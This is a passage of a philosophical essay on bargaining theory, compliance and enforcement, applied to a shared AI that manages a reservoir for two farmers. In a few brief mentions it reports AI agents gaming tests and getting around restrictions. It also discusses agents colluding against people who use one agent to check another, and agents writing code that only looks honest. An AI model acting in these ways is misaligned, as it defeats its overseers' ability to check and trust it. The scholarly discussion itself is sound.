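Even an accurate account of how a division arose wouldn't justify it. In these models, equal division spreads because it wastes less cake, and the same process can lead greens to accept 3. O'Connor uses this to argue against Nozick's view that holdings are just if they arise through just steps. Her players ask freely for what they want and nobody forces them to accept, yet one group gets less only because of how the learning happened to go. A contractarian would have to add that the greens still gain, since 3 is better than nothing. A contractualist would say that the greens can object to a rule that gives them less because of their colour, even if it arose peacefully.

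### What people call fair

People who play the plain cake game in experiments nearly always split the cake equally. Results vary more when the players differ from each other. In 1993, Binmore and three colleagues used a game in which Nash's rule and equal gains lead to different outcomes. Groups of subjects first practised against computers that steered each group towards a particular outcome, then played one another. When asked afterwards what was fair, subjects tended to name what their own group had ended up doing. This fits Binmore's view that ideas of fairness adapt to what people can get. Because a few rounds of practice can shift these ideas, they are also a poor independent check on a bargain.

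Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, asked whether even people with no stake in a matter make moral judgments that favour the stronger party. They ran five experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so his bargaining position is weaker.

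Participants rated how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, on a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. Across seven stories, the average was 60 when the stronger man asked and 42 when the weaker man did. The gap was over 40 points in a story about closing a business deal, and too small to be statistically reliable in one about rescuing paintings from the rain. In a second experiment, participants rated flatly refusing to do the job. Refusal by the stronger man averaged 53, close to neutral, and refusal by the weaker man averaged 32. So participants disapproved of the weaker man's refusal more strongly than they approved of the stronger man's.

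The participants may not have been deferring to power. Suppose Frank's ring is worth 100 to him, Sam's watch is worth 10 to Sam, and getting muddy reduces either one's gain by 5. If Frank goes down, the gains are 95 and 10, with a product of 950. If Sam goes, they are 100 and 5, with a product of 500. Frank should go under Nash's rule, but also under a rule that makes the gains as equal as possible. Participants may have thought that the person who benefits most should get muddy.

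The third experiment varied how much the weaker party had at stake. Le Pargneux and Cushman expected people to judge his refusal more harshly as his position got worse, but the ratings barely moved. Raising his bonus in the business story from $1,000 to $100,000 lowered the average rating from about 25 to 21. This doesn't count against a bargaining theory, because when the only question is which of two people does a job, under Nash's rule the one with more at stake does it, whether he has slightly more or a thousand times more.

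Their last experiment gave one party better alternatives instead. In one story, described in The Psychologist, Brian has more business partners than George, and participants thought it appropriate for Brian to put in less effort for the same benefit. Here George does more work because he has fewer options, which looks much more like a reward for power. The researchers concluded that "combating inequality may require going against some of our moral intuitions".

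People don't always reason this way. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that it depends on whether people see the situation as a bargain. People think it fair to favour the party with more bargaining power when the two are bargaining, and the disadvantaged party when they aren't. A preprint, *Hard bargains and even splits*, reports the same pattern across several cultures. The same family might accept (80, 30) as the result of a negotiation between Ana and Ben, but reject it as the AI's own way of sharing out the water.

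In a commentary, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two bargains predicted by Nash's theory and found stronger disapproval. In one scenario, over 80 percent of participants considered the Nash outcome immoral. In the other, the most common answer was that it was immoral. This doesn't contradict Le Pargneux and Cushman, because they asked about a request or a refusal rather than the morality of an outcome. Someone may think an employer is entitled to drive a hard bargain and still think the resulting wage is wrong. But two scenarios are too few to estimate how often people reject the outcomes Nash's rule selects.

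For someone choosing an AI's target, people's judgments of fairness are better evidence of what they will tolerate than of what is justified. If most people approve of Brian's shorter hours, few will support George when he complains. Under Scanlon's test, the question is whether George has good reason to object. A survey can help by revealing burdens that nobody had noticed, but majority approval doesn't settle the question.

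### Choosing an AI's principle behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Rawls's device in five online studies with 2,508 people, built around a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could either help the players who were worst off at the start or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards.

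The veil made people more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. In the first, it multiplied the odds of that choice by about 9, but there were so few participants that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38. In the next two, which were much larger, it roughly doubled the odds. In one of these, participants steered a figure around a virtual field in real time.

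In the fifth study the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no reliable effect. The original descriptions had told participants that the AI would help the "most disadvantaged", so that wording may partly explain the earlier results. With 235 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how people behind a veil should treat risk, but participants' attitudes to risk predicted little about their choices. In the first study, risk attitudes accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's own explanations accounted for about 51 percent. People wrote those explanations after choosing, so some may have described a choice as fair when they had made it for other reasons. The stakes were also much smaller than in choosing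 the terms of one's whole life, since the largest harvest bonus was only £1.50.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. This bears on Binmore's claim that people won't keep to a deal they only imagined making. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and benefited from it now held a good field, where the other principle would pay them more. Among them, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil stood by their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. People who had chosen the largest harvest and then landed in a poor field mostly abandoned that principle, whether or not they had chosen it behind the veil. But the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by standing by their choice.

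Participants had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and others found support for a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total. On the farm, a minimum of 30 each would lead to (80, 30), where Ben does better than at (120, 0) but much worse than at (48, 48). The game also left out anyone like Chandra, who is outside the group but whom the AI could still harm. Weidinger and colleagues say that such evidence can inform a normative debate but cannot settle it.

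### Asking language models instead

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues gave four open language models surveys about income, social mobility and migration, modelled on Rawls's veil of ignorance. Some models, such as phi4, leaned towards equality, while others, such as gemma3, favoured utilitarian or riskier outcomes. This split resembles the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi.

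Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared models' divisions of resources with human preferences and with standards such as Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The models failed to use money to even out unequal divisions. Some behaved very differently when they could pick a division from a menu instead of working one out themselves. A designer who asks a model what people would agree to may therefore get different answers depending on whether the model must propose a division or choose from a list.

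Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes stricter tests. Researchers would ask a model the same question with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, then as someone who doesn't know which they will be. One version would specify equal chances of being anyone, since that assumption leads to Harsanyi's answer. He would also use invented groups, called Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model can't fall back on familiar opinions about real ones. Comparing a model before and after its developers train it to be a helpful assistant could help show whether a preference for equality comes from human writing in general or from the developers.

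Even a model that passed every test would have shown only that it reasons consistently. Neuman writes that twenty trillion tokens of training text "cannot turn an 'is' into an 'ought'", and that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.

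## Constrained maximization as a reason to keep the bargain

Ana and Ben may both think their terms fair and still break them, because each can do better by cheating once the other has complied. Hobbes gave this reasoning to a character called the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole is happy to make agreements, but he thinks reason tells him to keep one only when doing so benefits him. Philosophers call the question he raises the *compliance problem*, and it is pressing for Gauthier because his bargainers have no moral motive to keep their agreements.

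Binmore argued that neighbours who meet again can punish each other for breaking a bargain. The threat of punishment works less well in a final season, or when nobody will notice the breach. Gauthier wanted a reason to comply that would hold even in a single encounter.

Suppose Ana and Ben will share the reservoir for one last summer, and each has promised to leave some water for the other. On a fresh scale from 0 to 1, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with Ana's first:

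| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the deal | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Ana cheats | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Ana gets 1/3 more by cheating, whatever Ben does. The same is true of Ben, so two people who reason like the Foole end up with 1/3 each.

### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier asks what kind of person it is in one's interest to be before asking what to do. Esmaeili (2021) goes through the argument step by step in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever serves him best, given what he expects the others to do. A *constrained maximizer* follows a joint plan if she expects the others to follow it too and the result would be nearly fair and nearly optimal. When she thinks she is dealing with a straightforward maximizer, she behaves like one, so he can't simply take advantage of her.

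The Foole can reply that he does better by exploiting constrained maximizers than by becoming one. If they make up half the population, and he gets 1 from each of them and 1/3 from everyone else, he averages 2/3. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 from other constrained maximizers and 1/3 from everyone else, so she averages only 1/2.

But this holds only if constrained maximizers cooperate with the Foole, and they cooperate only with people they believe are constrained. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, he would never find a victim and would get 1/3 every time, while constrained maximizers would still average 1/2.

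Gauthier realistically assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty.

### When constraint pays

Three numbers describe a translucent population:

- *r* is the share of people who are constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to spot a straightforward one who has spotted her, so that he exploits her.

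Everyone starts from the 1/3 that non-cooperation gives. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 when she meets one of her own kind and they recognize each other, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses her 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer fools her, with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 when he fools someone, with probability *rq*. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

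constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The first is larger when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Collecting the terms in *q* gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation when half the population are constrained maximizers, and more than eleven times as likely when only a tenth are. Even when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, recognition has to be more than twice as likely, because the gain from cheating (2/3) is twice the gain from cooperating (1/3).

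Larger gains from cooperation make the condition easier to meet. If cooperation yielded 0.9 and non-cooperation 0.1, a ratio above 1.25 would be enough at *r* = 1/2. So a shared AI that creates a great deal of value lowers the ratio needed to make honesty worthwhile, provided it doesn't raise the rewards of cheating just as much.

The condition also has a tipping point. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, people do better as constrained maximizers only when more than a third of the population is already constrained. Below that share, even those who are already constrained do better by giving it up. Gauthier's argument therefore gives a newcomer to an honest society a reason to be honest, but it gives no such reason to the first honest person in a society of Fooles.

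Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raised a related objection. He improved the derivation by allowing for constrained maximizers who mistake one another for cheats, but argued that it still covers only a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everybody is choosing a disposition at the same time, nobody can take *r* as given.

Gauthier thought people could change *p* and *q*. He held that constraint won't benefit anyone who fails to develop the ability to detect insincerity, but that this failure is irrational. The advice is sound, but would-be cheats can practise seeming sincere too. People also tend to learn to read one another over years of dealings, so translucency is probably lowest among strangers, where Gauthier most needs it.

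*Translucent Players* (2014) presents a version of the idea in which others may detect a player's change of strategy and respond to it. With Gauthier's payoffs, suppose Ana expects Ben to keep the deal, but thinks that if she decides to cheat, he may notice and cheat as well. Cheating then brings her 1 if he doesn't notice and 1/3 if he does, so she does better by keeping the deal if the chance of his noticing is more than one half. This version doesn't require her to have a lasting disposition, only that Ben is likely enough to detect her decision in time to respond.

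### Refusing unfair terms

The argument so far supports keeping agreements whatever their terms. Gauthier also held that a constrained maximizer should be *narrowly compliant*, accepting only terms that are fair or nearly so. A *broadly compliant* agent would cooperate on any terms that leave it better off than not cooperating.

On the original farm scale, with the fallback at (0, 0), suppose Ana knows that Ben will keep any deal that gives him more than nothing. She can offer (116, 3), and he will accept and comply. If she knows that he will refuse anything much worse than the 36 he gets under minimax relative concession, she has to offer something close to (72, 36). Gauthier uses this second disposition, narrow compliance, to tie fairness to stability, since people would be willing to keep only nearly fair terms.

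The argument is stronger for two people than for a large group. If Ben is one of thousands who deal with Ana, refusing loses him a deal and hardly affects what she offers the rest. He would prefer to let others hold out for fair terms while he accepts whatever she offers. This is the free-rider problem that Kraus and Coleman found, and Koons showed that it is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In his illustration, two people who both refuse unfair deals get 2 each, and two who both accept them get 1 each. If only one refuses, the refuser gets 0 and the other gets 3.

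Koons's repair is for people to refuse unfair terms, refuse to deal with anyone who accepts them, refuse to deal with anyone who deals with such people, and so on without end. Someone who takes a bad bargain then loses the chance to deal with everyone who would refuse it. In his revised figures, people who hold out together get 3 each, and a person who gives in gets 1.

This works only once enough people have joined, and it is a harsh way to treat a poor man who accepts a bad wage. It also doesn't settle what counts as fair. Koons points out that there are infinitely many such dispositions, one for each conception of fairness, and that defining fairness is a coordination problem. Everyone holding out for the Nash solution would be as stable as everyone holding out for Gauthier's. If Ana insists on exactly (72, 36) and Ben on exactly (60, 45), neither gets anything. The compliance argument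 therefore gives principals a reason to settle on some shared standard of fairness, but it doesn't determine which one.

### After the other side has complied

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting both fields together. But whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it, and since both know this, they work alone and lose their crops.

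Suppose Ana is a constrained maximizer. Ben recognizes this and works in her field on Monday, expecting her help on Tuesday. By Tuesday, she already has all the help she wanted. Gauthier has shown, at most, that it was rational for her to be the kind of person who would help Ben in return. Parfit objected that this doesn't make it rational to help. He imagined a man who, when an armed robber breaks in, takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

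Gauthier answered that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. As stated, this principle is too broad. A person may benefit from being known to carry out ruinous threats, and the principle would then make it rational to carry out such a threat even after it has failed.

Gauthier's 1994 essay "Assure and Threaten" separates the two cases. If Ana keeps her word on Tuesday, she ends up with 2/3, more than the 1/3 she would have had if nobody had trusted her. Someone who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if he had never made it, so this comparison rules out ruinous threats. But the Foole will ask why he should compare his 2/3 with a past he can no longer change when he could get 1 now by breaking his word.

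Some game theorists thought the whole project was confused. Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that authorities in the field have disputed whether the prisoner's dilemma is a suitable tool for moral theory. On one view, the payoffs already include everything that motivates a player, so a person who cooperates shows only that she wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, answers that payoffs can record what a person would choose if the outcome were hers alone to decide. That definition doesn't determine how she will act when the outcome also depends on someone else, so Gauthier's claim is coherent, though it may be false.

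Sugden also has a more sympathetic reading of constrained maximization, which he regards as a contractarian variety of what economists call team reasoning. Two footballers have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both move left, 11 percent if both move right, and none if they move in different directions. A player who asks what he should do, given what he expects of his teammate, gets no definite answer, because moving right is best only if his teammate does too. A team reasoner asks instead "what should we do?", and the answer is obviously that both should move right. On Tuesday, Ana would likewise be carrying out her half of a two-day plan that was best for the pair. But both footballers want the goal, whereas Ana has an option that is better for her and worse for Ben. The Foole can therefore understand the question about "we" and still see no reason to ask it.

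### Danielson's programs

Parfit's objection depends on Ana deciding again on Tuesday. A computer program needn't decide again, because its author chooses once and the program then does what the code specifies. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson treated dispositions as programs that can read and run one another before they move.

A constrained maximizer, as a program, cooperates if the other program would cooperate in return. Danielson preferred a more discriminating one, which he called *reciprocal cooperation*. It cooperates only if the other would cooperate in return and would also defect if it defected. The difference shows up against a program that cooperates with everybody:

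| Payoff to | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a constrained maximizer | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the constrained maximizer in every column and better in the first, because there it cheats the one program that never cheats. If self-interest is the only ground for having a disposition, this result is awkward for Gauthier, who meant his argument to lead to something like morality.

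Part of the result is defensible. Cheats benefit from unconditional cooperators, so a society that makes life hard for unconditional cooperators will have fewer cheats, much as Koons's choosy people discourage those who accept unfair terms. But Koons's people only refuse to deal, whereas Danielson's program exploits unconditional cooperators for the full payoff of 1. A defender of Gauthier could write a third program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against anyone who exploits them. If enough others ran it, exploiting unconditional cooperators would no longer be advantageous. But this brings back the tipping point, because the first few copies would give up gains without changing anything.

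Such programs are also harder to write than to describe. If one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite, they can run forever without either making a move. Even a constrained maximizer may get stuck against a copy of itself, because each program's move depends on the other's. Danielson had to build approximations that could finish.

### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made Gauthier's transparency literal by proposing that each player submit a program that receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) reviews the idea and some of the programs developed from it.

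Tennenholtz's example, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two copies cooperate. With Gauthier's payoffs, a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1/3 instead of 2/3, which makes cooperation an equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma. But CliqueBot is brittle, since two programs that follow this same rule and differ by one comma will defect against each other.

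A program called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It can therefore cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, and no opponent can exploit it. When it meets a copy of itself, the reasoning seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. The argument resembles a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that the two cooperate would make them cooperate, so by similar reasoning the proof exists.

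Duclaux and colleagues wrote out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also studied programs that can't fully read their opponents. Each program gets only a belief about its opponent, meaning a set of probabilities over the programs the opponent may have submitted. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. More transparency also makes Gauthier's condition easier to meet, because better information raises *p* and lowers *q*. Unlike Gauthier, Duclaux and colleagues worry that cooperation between AI agents may be collusion against the people who use one agent to check another. Chandra has a similar reason to worry about how smoothly Ana's and Ben's agents cooperate.

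Full transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee fair terms either. Suppose Ana's and Ben's programs both carry out (116, 3) if their texts match and otherwise leave the system off. Neither person can gain by changing programs, so this lopsided deal is as stable as (72, 36). Ben could protect himself through narrow compliance, by submitting code that rejects any deal giving him less than 33. But if Ana first published code that rejects any deal giving her less than 116, Ben would gain by accepting her terms.

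In 2013 a tournament let programmers enter programs that could read one another's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A successor tournament instead gave entrants a safe way to simulate an opponent. Simulation can also loop for ever, but in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld showed that the chain of simulations is bound to end if a program sometimes cooperates at random without simulating its opponent.

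Language models can write such programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language-model agents submitted programs that read each other's code before playing. The agents developed their own systems for parsing an opponent's program and adapted their strategies, which is evidence that language models can exercise the skill Gauthier wanted people to cultivate. But an agent that can parse an honest program can presumably also write one that only looks honest, so the evidence doesn't show that the ratio of *p* to *q* will improve.

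Reading a program that an agent has written is also different from reading the agent. A short program can be inspected line by line, but a language model consists of billions of numbers that its developer usually keeps private, and nobody can yet prove how it will behave in every case. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same family of models. Such agents are translucent at best. They could still cooperate safely if each handed its decision to a short program that both could read, and if each had some assurance, from a source outside the two programs, that the program on display is the one that will run.

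### Complying without being watched

Scanlon doesn't need a separate reason for keeping the bargain, because the wish to justify oneself to others is a reason both to accept a principle and to act on it. Once Ben has worked in her field on Monday, Ana could not justify to him staying at home on Tuesday, whether or not he can tell what she intends, and even if she were leaving the valley on Wednesday.

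A contractualist could reasonably reject a principle that required her to go on helping people who never help in return, so she may treat known cheats much as a constrained maximizer does. The two behave differently when cheating is safe. A constrained maximizer has no reason of her own to spare Danielson's unconditional cooperator, unless doing so affects how others treat her. Under Scanlon's test, he has an obvious complaint against a principle that permits people to exploit his trust.

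None of this would persuade the Foole, who doesn't mind wronging Ben. Gauthier at least tries to give him a reason he would recognize, and it is a good one if people are translucent and enough of them are honest. If too few are honest, the reason fails, and Ben will need some means other than argument to get his water.

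## A shared AI as enforcer of the bargain

Ben could turn to force, and the AI he already shares with Ana could supply it in three ways. It could carry out the agreed target by opening and closing the sluice gates itself, so neither of them has to trust the other to leave water. This controls only the water that flows through the system, so Ana could still pump from the reservoir at night. The AI could also monitor the pumps and the water level and tell both of them what it finds, leaving the response to them. Or it could punish violations itself, for instance by cutting Ana's share or paying Ben out of a deposit she made at the start.

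Each job needs a different kind of power. To meet the target, the AI only has to control the gates. To monitor, it has to see into both farms. To punish Ana, it has to be able to hurt her against her will, so she must be unable to switch it off.

Monitoring alone is sometimes enough to sustain a bargain. Binmore's neighbours keep their bargains because they notice breaches and respond to them, and accurate reports also help Gauthier's constrained maximizers recognize one another. But in the last summer, Ana has no later season of cooperation to lose, so a report that she cheated doesn't help Ben unless someone penalizes her.

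### How large the penalty must be

In the prisoner's dilemma used for constrained maximization, cheating gains a party 1/3 whatever the other one does. Let *d* be the chance that the AI detects a breach and *F* the penalty, in the same units. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

*dF* > 1/3

Once this holds, keeping the deal is best for Ana even if she expects Ben to cheat, so neither needs to know anything about the other's character. A penalty of 0.38 is enough if the chance of detection is 90 percent, but if the chance is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 3.3, more than three times the most anyone can get by cheating.

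Monitors also accuse innocent people. If *f* is the chance that the AI wrongly flags someone who kept the deal, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*F* > 1/3, and each honest party loses *fF* on average. With *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, the penalty has to exceed about 0.42, and each honest party loses about 0.04. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 1.67, and each honest party loses about 0.5. That leaves them with about 0.17, half of what they would get if everyone cheated. The smallest penalty that deters cheating is 1/(3(*d* − *f*)), so enforcement leaves honest people better off than if everyone cheated only when *d* is more than twice *f*.

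This loss disappears if the penalty goes to the other party as compensation, because two honest people then receive, on average, as much as they wrongly pay. In the reservoir case, a transfer of more than 1/3 from a cheat to his victim would keep even the Foole honest. Christoffersen and colleagues gave AI agents contracts of roughly this kind in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). The agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, and can agree beforehand on binding transfers of reward under stated conditions. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough range of contracts, agents that can observe everything in their environment reach the largest possible total reward in equilibrium.

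The result is about the total, which a contract can divide very unevenly. Suppose Ana can make Ben one final offer. She can charge him almost 1/3 for signing, since he gets only 1/3 without a deal. Both then keep the agreement, and she ends up with nearly 1, about as much as a successful cheat would get.

### Fair terms when nobody has to be willing

On the farm's original scale, Ana might propose (112, 6). She would concede about 7 percent of her best possible gain, and Ben would concede 90 percent of his. Ben would still do better than his fallback of 0, so the deal is mutually advantageous.

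Without an enforcer, this offer is risky for Ana because Ben may sign, break the deal at the first safe opportunity, and leave them both with nothing. If he would willingly keep (72, 36), she should offer that unless she thinks (112, 6) has at least a 64 percent chance of lasting, because 72 is 64 percent of 112. Gauthier's narrow compliance, the disposition to keep only fair or nearly fair terms, protects Ben by keeping that chance low. A reliable enforcer makes the deal almost certain to last, so Ana would give up as much as 40 units to have one.

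Ben can still refuse to sign. Enforcement doesn't change the bargaining, so equally patient bargainers would still agree on (60, 45). In Rubinstein's model, where the parties take turns making offers, Ben would accept (112, 6) only if he discounted the future at about fourteen times Ana's rate. He might be that impatient if his crop will die this week. Once it rains, he is no longer desperate, but the AI still holds him to the terms he accepted when he was.

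How much of Gauthier's argument still holds depends on the enforcer's accuracy and the penalties it may use. Suppose the AI may take away all of Ben's gains, returning him to 0, but may do nothing worse. Suppose also that he could get 45 by pumping at night, whatever the terms, if he isn't caught. If the chance of catching him is *d*, he keeps the deal only if his agreed share is greater than 45(1 − *d*).

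| Terms | Chance of detection needed to hold Ben to them |
|---|---|
| (72, 36) | more than 20% |
| (90, 22.5) | more than 50% |
| (112, 6) | more than 87% |

So fair terms are still easier to maintain when the monitor is fallible and penalties are capped. This is a weaker version of Gauthier's link between fairness and stability, and it weakens further as technology improves. If the AI catches 99 percent of breaches, Ben will comply for anything above 0.45. If the AI may also push him below 0, Ana can secure his compliance even with a poor monitor.

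Gauthier could answer that terms people keep only out of fear aren't moral terms. That may be right, but it gives Ana no reason to offer Ben more. Gauthier also can't rely on his claim that rational bargainers would reach fair terms anyway, because he later abandoned that derivation. Ben's ability to break the deal is valuable to him, and he should demand fair terms before he gives it up.

Binmore shows that, with an outside enforcer, founders behind a veil of ignorance can commit themselves to (120, 0). This leaves Ben with less than Ana's hard bargain does, though the founders had an equal chance of being Ana or Ben. Binmore would also question whether the enforcer is really outside, because the people who own, repair and retrain it have interests of their own.

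### Hobbes's sovereign and Buchanan's robots

In Hobbes's account, the enforcer is not a party to the agreement. As Buchanan describes it, people at war with one another value peace so highly that they give up their powers of resistance to a sovereign, who then enforces the law as he sees fit. Ana and Ben would have to fear the sovereign instead of each other.

Buchanan wanted an enforcer with a narrower job. His *protective state* enforces the rights people defined in their constitutional contract, as an umpire applies the rules of a game without playing in it or sharing the winnings. He kept it separate from the productive state, which provides public goods. A shared AI could easily combine the two roles. If the same system watered the fields and policed the farmers, anyone who adjusted its farming goals might also change its policing.

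People have to choose the umpire from among themselves, though, and officials have interests of their own. In "The Punishment Dilemma", a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan therefore asked whether people could invent "robotlike entities" without interests or consciousness to do the enforcing. He imagined a television set that explodes if anyone moves it without first entering the owner's code. Thieves who knew about the device would leave the set alone, and honest people would have nothing to fear. He added that the device would never "rise up and become the master". But he didn't expect the public to accept it, and thought a court would probably make the owner compensate an injured thief.

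The exploding television cannot develop ambitions of its own because it only responds to a single event. A charter for a shared AI has to cover breaches that nobody thought to list. For example, if Ana digs a new well beside the reservoir, someone must decide whether that counts as taking reservoir water. An AI that can make this decision has discretion that the television lacked.

*The Protective State*, a paper on Buchanan's idea, argues that an enforcer can come to threaten liberty through its legitimate work, by interpreting open-ended rules, centralizing power, and building up skills and equipment for coercion. On the farm, cameras that Ana and Ben install to monitor the pumps can also record who visits whom. An AI that has learned to predict night-time pumping could probably also predict who is about to campaign against the charter.

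Current AI systems don't reliably follow their mandates. Evaluators have documented AI agents gaming tests or getting around restrictions.

### The punishment dilemma

Even an obedient enforcer leaves people with the problem that gave Buchanan's chapter its title. Punishment works by deterring people beforehand, but it takes place afterwards, when it can no longer prevent the crime and most people dislike inflicting it. His example gives utilities to A, an ordinary citizen with a say over punishment, and B, who may commit a petty theft. A's utility comes first:

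| | B obeys the law | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| The community punishes theft | 4, 2 | −2, −10 |
| The community lets thieves go | 4, 2 | −1, 4 |

Once B has stolen, A prefers to let him go, since punishing him would leave A with −2 rather than −1. If B can foresee this, he will steal. Suppose instead that the community commits in advance to a jail term, and that this prevents two thefts out of three. A's expected utility is then (2/3 × 4) + (1/3 × −2) = 2, compared with −1 if the community never punishes. So A should choose the penalty before any theft and resist the urge to relent afterward. Buchanan suggested giving an external agent irrevocable instructions to impose the penalty.

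A shared AI looks well suited to enforcing the bargain because it can carry out a penalty that Ana and Ben would be too soft-hearted to impose. But if they let themselves overrule it, anyone planning a breach will count on their pity. If they don't, they can't correct a wrongful penalty or release Ben from terms he accepted during a drought.

Irrevocable enforcement also removes the weaker party's ability to break the contract, which helped him in Buchanan's own theory. There, B's terms improved from 7 to 9 because A feared that B would stop respecting the contract. If a machine guaranteed B's compliance, A could leave him at 7.

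Buchanan noticed the further difficulty that people respond differently to threats. If the same jail term prevented only one theft in ten among a second group, A would get −1.4 by punishing them and −1 by letting them go. The efficient policy would set a different penalty for each group, but Buchanan doubted people would ever agree to this. An AI that knew Ana and Ben well could set a separate penalty for each. Ben might then face a larger fine than Ana for the same breach because the AI predicts he is harder to deter.

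### Justifying force to the people it falls on

Buchanan sees no question about anyone's right to punish, because members of the social contract have presumably chosen the legal penalties for breaking it. On this view, Ben chose his own fine when he signed. The argument doesn't cover Chandra, who signed nothing. If Ana and Ben have the AI guard their canal against him, that is, in Buchanan's theory, one more fact about how strong they are relative to him.

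A contractualist can justify the coercion only by a principle that the people coerced could not reasonably reject. Whether they could depends first on the terms being enforced. If Ben could reasonably reject a principle that lets Ana exploit a drought to obtain (112, 6), he can also reasonably reject one that lets a machine hold him to those terms. His signature doesn't settle the matter, because he had no acceptable alternative when he signed.

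Even if the terms are fair, the method of enforcing them also has to be justified. Scanlon argued that a person's complaint about a burden is weaker if she had a good opportunity to avoid it by choosing differently. Ana knows the rule against night pumping and can easily keep it, and Ben loses his crop if nobody stops her, so she couldn't reasonably reject a moderate fine. She could reasonably reject a ruinous fine if better monitoring would make a small one deter just as well. But better monitoring would also reveal more of her private life, so the charter has to weigh surveillance against the severity of fines.

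People who are wrongly accused have the strongest complaint, because they followed the rules. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would be intolerable unless they could appeal to someone other than the AI that accused them, and that person could reverse the penalty. Contractualists therefore have a reason to reject the irrevocable enforcer that Buchanan's dilemma seems to call for. They could accept an enforcer that ignores pleas for leniency but reverses a penalty when there is evidence of a mistake. The AI may keep Chandra away from the canal only if Ana and Ben also leave his well alone.

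### Treaties that an AI would keep

Some writers have imagined the same arrangement between great powers. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence could preserve a detailed specification of goals without losing information, and that institutions built on it could pursue those goals for millions of years. If such an institution enforced (112, 6), Ben's descendants would still bear the effects of his drought.

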